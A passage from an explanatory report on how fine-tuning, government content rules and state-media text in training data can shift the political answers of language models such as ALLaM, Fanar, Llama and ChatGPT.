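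Mixing in ordinary training data can weaken the effect. Graham and colleagues repeated the economics training with an equal number of general-purpose examples added. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original model in all ten political categories, while the right-leaning model differed in only two. In the Taiwan experiment, the model learned to censor even though the other examples outnumbered the censored ones by at least 33 to one. But that experiment tested the model on the same subject as the training examples, where one would expect a much stronger effect.

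The starting model mattered too. Graham and colleagues repeated the economics training on Google's open-weight Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters. It shifted in the same directions as GPT-4.1, but about a fifth as far to the right and about half as far to the left. Ten examples may therefore not have the same effect on Llama as on Qwen.

Two other studies support the general finding, though they provide less evidence about how few examples are enough. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) describes training identical models to give conservative or liberal answers on American politics. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) used a questionnaire that places people on a political map. In one test, fine-tuning a Gemma model on the data of interest changed its social score by far more than chance would explain, while training on a control set changed it only marginally.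 This suggests that the change came from the content of the examples, not just from further training.

None of these experiments trained a model to withhold facts or repeat a government's account. Changing a model's opinion on taxes may be easier or harder than getting it to deny a massacre that appears many times in its pretraining data. But the results are a reason to also test retrained models on subjects that the retraining didn't cover. Neither Perplexity nor Microsoft published a test of whether retraining R1 on Chinese politics had also changed its views on, say, American politics.

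## Government content rules on American base models

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 200 answers about economics shifted the political leaning of its answers, so a government could plausibly train an American model to follow its content rules at little cost. There is little evidence that any government has done so. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have both backed Arabic models built from American ones, and the developers say they adapted the answers to local culture and religion. But no published test seems to show these models refusing political questions that the American originals answer.

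The word "censorship" can refer to a law on what AI may write, a developer's effort to respect local customs, or a model's refusal to discuss politics. The table lists these separately because a law doesn't prove that anyone has changed a model, and a model that avoids recommending alcohol might still criticize a king.

| Case | American model | Legal requirement for the answers | Cultural or religious adaptation | Tests showing added political refusals |
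|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM (Saudi Arabia), 2024 versions | Llama 2 | none documented for the model | yes | none found |
| Fanar (Qatar) | Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | none documented for the model | yes, including political "sensitivities" | none found |
| ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates | ChatGPT | Emirati law limits the ordinary version | reported plan | none found |
| Public services in China built on Llama | Llama | yes | no documented case | none found |
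| Models sold to US federal agencies | any | yes, as a condition of sale | no documented case | none found |

### ALLaM and Humain Chat

ALLaM is a family of Arabic and English models that the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, began developing. Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) describe four of them in *ALLaM*. Three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, started from Meta's Llama 2. SDAIA trained the fourth, with 7 billion parameters, from scratch.

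Llama 2 handled Arabic poorly and often split words into single letters. SDAIA's engineers added Arabic word pieces to its vocabulary and then continued its pretraining, training it to predict the next word in a large body of new text. Meta had pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and SDAIA added 1.2 trillion for the two smaller models and 600 billion for the largest. About 45% of the new text was Arabic, half of it machine-translated from English.

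The engineers then fine-tuned the models on roughly 6 million example conversations, drawn partly from local institutes that specialize in subjects such as Arabic, history and politics. Finally, they used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. They collected 25,854 pairs in which people had checked the preferred answer, and used the model to write more rejected answers. The prompts covered subjects including Middle Eastern culture, religions, human rights and illegal activities.

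Political rules could have entered at this last stage, because someone had to decide what counts as a good answer about human rights in Saudi Arabia. Bari and colleagues do not publish the reviewers' instructions or examples of their choices. They state only a general goal of supporting the cultural values of the Arabic-speaking world, so the paper is evidence of cultural adaptation but not of political censorship.

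Their tests don't settle the matter either. Human evaluators compared ALLaM's 13-billion-parameter model with other models in seven areas, including politics, using ten two-part questions in each. They looked for answers that were coherent, grammatical, reasonable and free of toxicity and bias, so a well-written answer that repeated the government's position could easily pass.

Humain Chat, the Saudi chatbot that runs on ALLaM, is a different case because its model isn't built on an American one. Humain, the national AI company, took over ALLaM in May 2025 and trained a new 34-billion-parameter version from scratch, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. SDAIA trained the smaller, downloadable model from scratch too, instead of starting from Llama, according to HUMAIN's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview*.

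The Saudi state could influence the chatbot, since Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain's board, which also includes government ministers (Saudi Gazette). Gizmodo's *Saudi AI firm launches halal chatbot* calls it "unquestionably true" that the chatbot may follow the government's censorship requests, but bases this on the country's record of restricting speech, not on a test. Humain itself describes the chatbot in cultural terms, as "fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage" (quoted in The New Arab's *Halal-GPT*, 2025).

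To find out whether SDAIA added political refusals to an American model, researchers would need to put the same questions to Llama 2 and one of the 2024 ALLaM models based on it. They should ask in both Arabic and English, since Llama 2 might answer badly in Arabic only because its Arabic is weak.

### Fanar

The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, develops Fanar, and Qatar's communications ministry sponsored the first version. *Fanar* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a service with two language models. QCRI built the 9-billion-parameter Fanar Prime by continuing to pretrain Google's open-weight Gemma 2 on about 1 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter Fanar Star was QCRI's own model.

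The American base model probably had little influence on the service's political answers. Software sent questions involving science, mathematics or reasoning to Fanar Prime and most others to Fanar Star. For questions about Islam, the service looked up passages on websites that QCRI considered authoritative. Someone who downloaded Fanar Prime would not get the routing or the religious sources.

In *Fanar 2.0*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) replaced both models with Fanar-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and started from Gemma 3. They continued its pretraining on about 120 billion tokens, fine-tuned it on nearly 4 million examples and trained it on 280,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

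Some of these examples were for what QCRI calls cultural alignment, which covers social norms, family values, public conduct, religious traditions, and "political and regional sensitivities". The team began with answers that users had flagged, sorted them by theme and turned them into templates for new prompts. Other language models then wrote a culturally aligned answer and a misaligned one for each theme, and the team trained Fanar to prefer the aligned one. For the misaligned answers, the team deliberately used models without safety training.

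This method could teach a model to avoid frank answers on political subjects. If a prompt asked about a ruler's conduct and the unrestricted model criticized him, that criticism could become the answer the model is trained to reject. But Abbas and colleagues give no political examples, so it is unclear whether any training pair worked this way.

The published examples cover other topics and illustrate the ratings of FanarGuard, a separate 4-billion-parameter model that checks prompts and answers for the Fanar service. It gives each answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for cultural alignment. Answers in the "safe but culturally misaligned" group include advice to keep a distance from disapproving parents, a rum cake recipe, and a description of sex before marriage as a personal choice.

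People often disagree about what is culturally appropriate. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) had human raters score answers to more than 1,000 prompts about social norms. The filter's scores were off by 0.79 points on average, while the raters differed from one another by 0.80. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of whether models' answers suit Arab culture, includes political conflicts in its definition of "Arabic cultural safety issues". A developer could therefore describe political rules as cultural ones, though the label alone doesn't prove that QCRI did.

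QCRI's tests suggest that the training changed how Fanar answers without making it more reluctant to answer in general. On an in-house test of Arabic cultural alignment, Fanar-27B scored 4.32 and Google's own chat version of Gemma 3 scored 3.34. On tests for unnecessary refusals, where a higher score is better, they scored 94.66 and 94.64 respectively. A model could still match Gemma on ordinary questions while refusing a few about Qatar's royal family.

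An outside comparison doesn't fill this gap either. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a rival family of Arabic models, reports average safety scores of 92.9 for the earlier Gemma-based Fanar and 80.8 for the downloadable ALLaM model that SDAIA trained from scratch. Refusals can raise a safety score, so a high one is not evidence of openness. The paper also uses a benchmark that scores answers on regional subjects from both the government's and the opposition's perspectives, which is a promising way to detect political slant.

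The best test would compare Fanar-27B with Gemma 3 on questions about Qatar, such as its treatment of migrant workers, and on matched questions about other countries. Those countries should include China, because Alibaba's Qwen models generated some of Fanar's training conversations and its Arabic reasoning examples, and helped select which examples to keep. A model meant to reflect Qatari values could have picked up a few of the Chinese government's positions by accident, though the risk is probably small because most of the reasoning examples were mathematical.

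### A version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

The strongest report of a government seeking political changes to an American model concerns ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI does not release. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes plans for a version for the UAE that would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. G42 is an AI conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. One person who worked on the project told Semafor that the UAE hopes the chatbot will follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

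That comes from a single unnamed source describing a hope, and the details were still under discussion. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the UAE government, as quoted in a blog post by Amrani (2026). Amrani also wonders why the UAE isn't using its own language models. To save money, OpenAI chose to fine-tune an existing model rather than train a new one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*.

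OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT to ordinary users in the UAE, with changes where Emirati law prohibits certain content. The law requires these changes whether or not the government's version is ever released.

OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* (February 2026) would forbid much of what Semafor's source described. It allows ChatGPT's language or tone to be adapted to a country, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires an omission, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

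If OpenAI follows these rules, it can adapt a version to the monarchy's political line only in fairly superficial ways. If it makes an exception for a government customer, outsiders may find this hard to detect, because they may not have access to that version. No one has published a test of such a version, and there is no clear evidence that OpenAI has delivered one.

### China's registered-model rule

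A company in China can download Llama, but it can't simply use it to run a public chat service. The February 2024 technical document that preceded China's national standard requires a provider building on another company's foundation model (the general-purpose model underneath a service) to choose one registered with the authorities. Since April 2024, the internet regulator has also told providers of public AI apps to display the name and registration number of the model they use.

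No American model is known to have completed this process. A company that wants to use Llama could instead train it further and try to register the result as its own model. That model would have to meet China's requirements for political answers, so the rule gives developers a reason to train Llama to meet them. It is unclear how much a company must change Llama before the regulator treats the result as a new model.

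The requirement covers services offered to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures on generative AI do not apply to a company that uses Llama only for its own staff, a university that uses it for research, or a service that operates only abroad.

All this establishes a legal requirement, but it doesn't show that anyone has met it by retraining Llama. DeepSeek's distilled Llama models do refuse some Chinese political topics, but nothing suggests that DeepSeek made them to satisfy the registration rule. Documenting such a case would require a registered service, proof that its model came from Llama, and a comparison of its political answers with Llama's.

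### US federal rules on "unbiased" AI

The United States also has content rules for language models, though they apply only to what federal agencies buy. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. The order requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

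The order requires new contracts to include compliance terms, and if an agency cancels a contract because a vendor won't fix a violation, the vendor must pay to remove the model. But the order also directs officials to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results, and to avoid demanding its weights where practicable.

The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on December 11, 2025, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must at least obtain a vendor's acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles, all of which a vendor can provide without changing the model's parameters.

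No developer seems to have announced retraining a model because of the order. Companies may have done so quietly, since federal contracts are valuable and the only dogma the order names is associated with the left. But a change in a model's political answers after July 2025 would not prove this, because developers adjust these answers for many reasons. Proof would require a developer's own account, or two versions of a model that differ only in training for the federal market.

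The order differs from China's rules in content and is also narrower in scope. An American company can sell a model that violates both principles to anyone except the federal government, while a Chinese company needs approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public.

### State media in training data

Governments can also influence American models without a law or a contract, through the text that developers collect from the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports six studies that tested this. The paper, which Osmonbekov reported on, found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Its most direct evidence comes from an experiment on Llama 2.

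The researchers took the 13-billion-parameter version, which had seen relatively little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one copy on newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted, another on articles with similar dates and subjects that the government controls but had not scripted, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese web pages. After each round, they gave the model ordinary post-training in English, asked it 144 questions about China, and compared its answers with those of a model that had skipped the extra pretraining.

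After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government on about 115 of the 144 questions (almost 80%). If the articles had no effect, the figure would be about half. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on random web pages both answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that it is not and described the country as a democracy.

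The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favorable, but less so. Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and the scripted articles add to it. The scripted articles and the unscripted news cover the same events, so a difference in subject matter can't easily explain why the scripted ones had a larger effect.

The 80% measures only how often the answer moved, so many of the changes could be slight. Llama 2's limited Chinese may also have made it unusually easy to influence. Another 6,400 pages might barely affect a model already trained on billions of Chinese pages. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1, but they caution that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

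The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those that share written characters with simplified Chinese. It was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, and weaker in Korean. English answers changed too, though less than Chinese ones.

### How much of it models read

Waight and colleagues looked for such material in 189 million Chinese documents from CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million, or 1.64%, shared long passages with scripted news or with articles from a government-approved study app, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic could complete 3% to 10% of distinctive state-media phrases from memory, so they had probably seen those phrases in training.

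A later study, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), found a lower share, with state media making up only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, another public training collection. Copying explains the gap well, because this study counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied text wherever it appeared. Only 12% of their matches in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, and 12% of the 1.64% that matched is also about 0.2%. The collections differ, so the close agreement is partly luck.

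State media make up a larger share of web pages in some other languages than in English. They account for 5.3% of Arabic pages in FineWeb-2, and 83% of those come from outlets whose editorial line a government controls. In English, all state media supply well under 1% of pages. The controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump occurred mainly because independent public broadcasters blocked the software that collects training data.

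To build ALLaM, SDAIA continued Llama 2's pretraining on 270 billion tokens of original Arabic, 71% of them from the web and 14% from news. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), 160 government organizations helped compile ALLaM's training data. This was in effect a far larger version of the experiment by Waight and colleagues, but without a comparison of the model's political answers before and after the added training. The direction of any slant is hard to guess, because many governments publish in Arabic and often contradict one another.

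### The comparison of 37 countries

Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Denmark, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Each country's own media are likely to supply much of a model's training text in that language about the country's politics. No Arab country qualifies, because Arabic speakers are spread across too many countries.

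They gave two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models about 134 questions on each country, in both the local language and English. GPT-4o judged which of the OpenAI models' answers were more favorable to the country, and Claude Opus did the same for the Anthropic models. Both judges were among the four models tested, so each also judged its own answers. The researchers compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, which ranks countries by how free their media are.

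In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to be more favorable in the local language than in English. In the freest countries, Anthropic's models were about equally favorable in both languages, and some of the others were somewhat less favorable in the local language. The pattern held when Chinese or Spanish replaced English.

This comparison can't prove that state media caused the difference, because people who live under a repressive government may also praise it online, out of fear or conviction, and a model would learn from their posts too. The Llama experiment provides evidence of cause, but only for China and only in small models. The two results support each other, and state control of the media is a good explanation for both, though the size of its effect in any one country remains uncertain.

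### Slant without refusals

Training a model to refuse changes how it responds to questions. In the Taiwan experiment by Naseh and colleagues, each censored example paired a question with R1's stock answer. State media articles contain no such pairs, but a model trained on them learns which statements tend to follow one another. If most Chinese text about China's political system calls it democratic, the model is likely to call it democratic too.

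Several of the usual signs of censorship are therefore missing. The model is unlikely to apologize or skip its reasoning, and its developer may not know about the slant. The best clue is a difference between languages, so a user who suspects a slant in a Chinese answer can ask the same question in English. This comparison is less useful for R1, which censors heavily in both languages.

This kind of slant may also be harder to remove. Ablating a signal for refusals would not help, because the model isn't refusing. Honesty training recovered facts that Qwen models had learned and then suppressed, but a model trained mostly on the official account may repeat it without suppressing anything. In the Llama experiment, the slant survived ordinary English post-training. Nobody seems to have tried decensoring methods on those models, which would be a useful test because the researchers know exactly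 what they added.

Developers could instead remove state media from the text before training. The simplest way would be to block government and news sites, but in CulturaX this would have missed 88% of the matching documents because other websites had copied the text.
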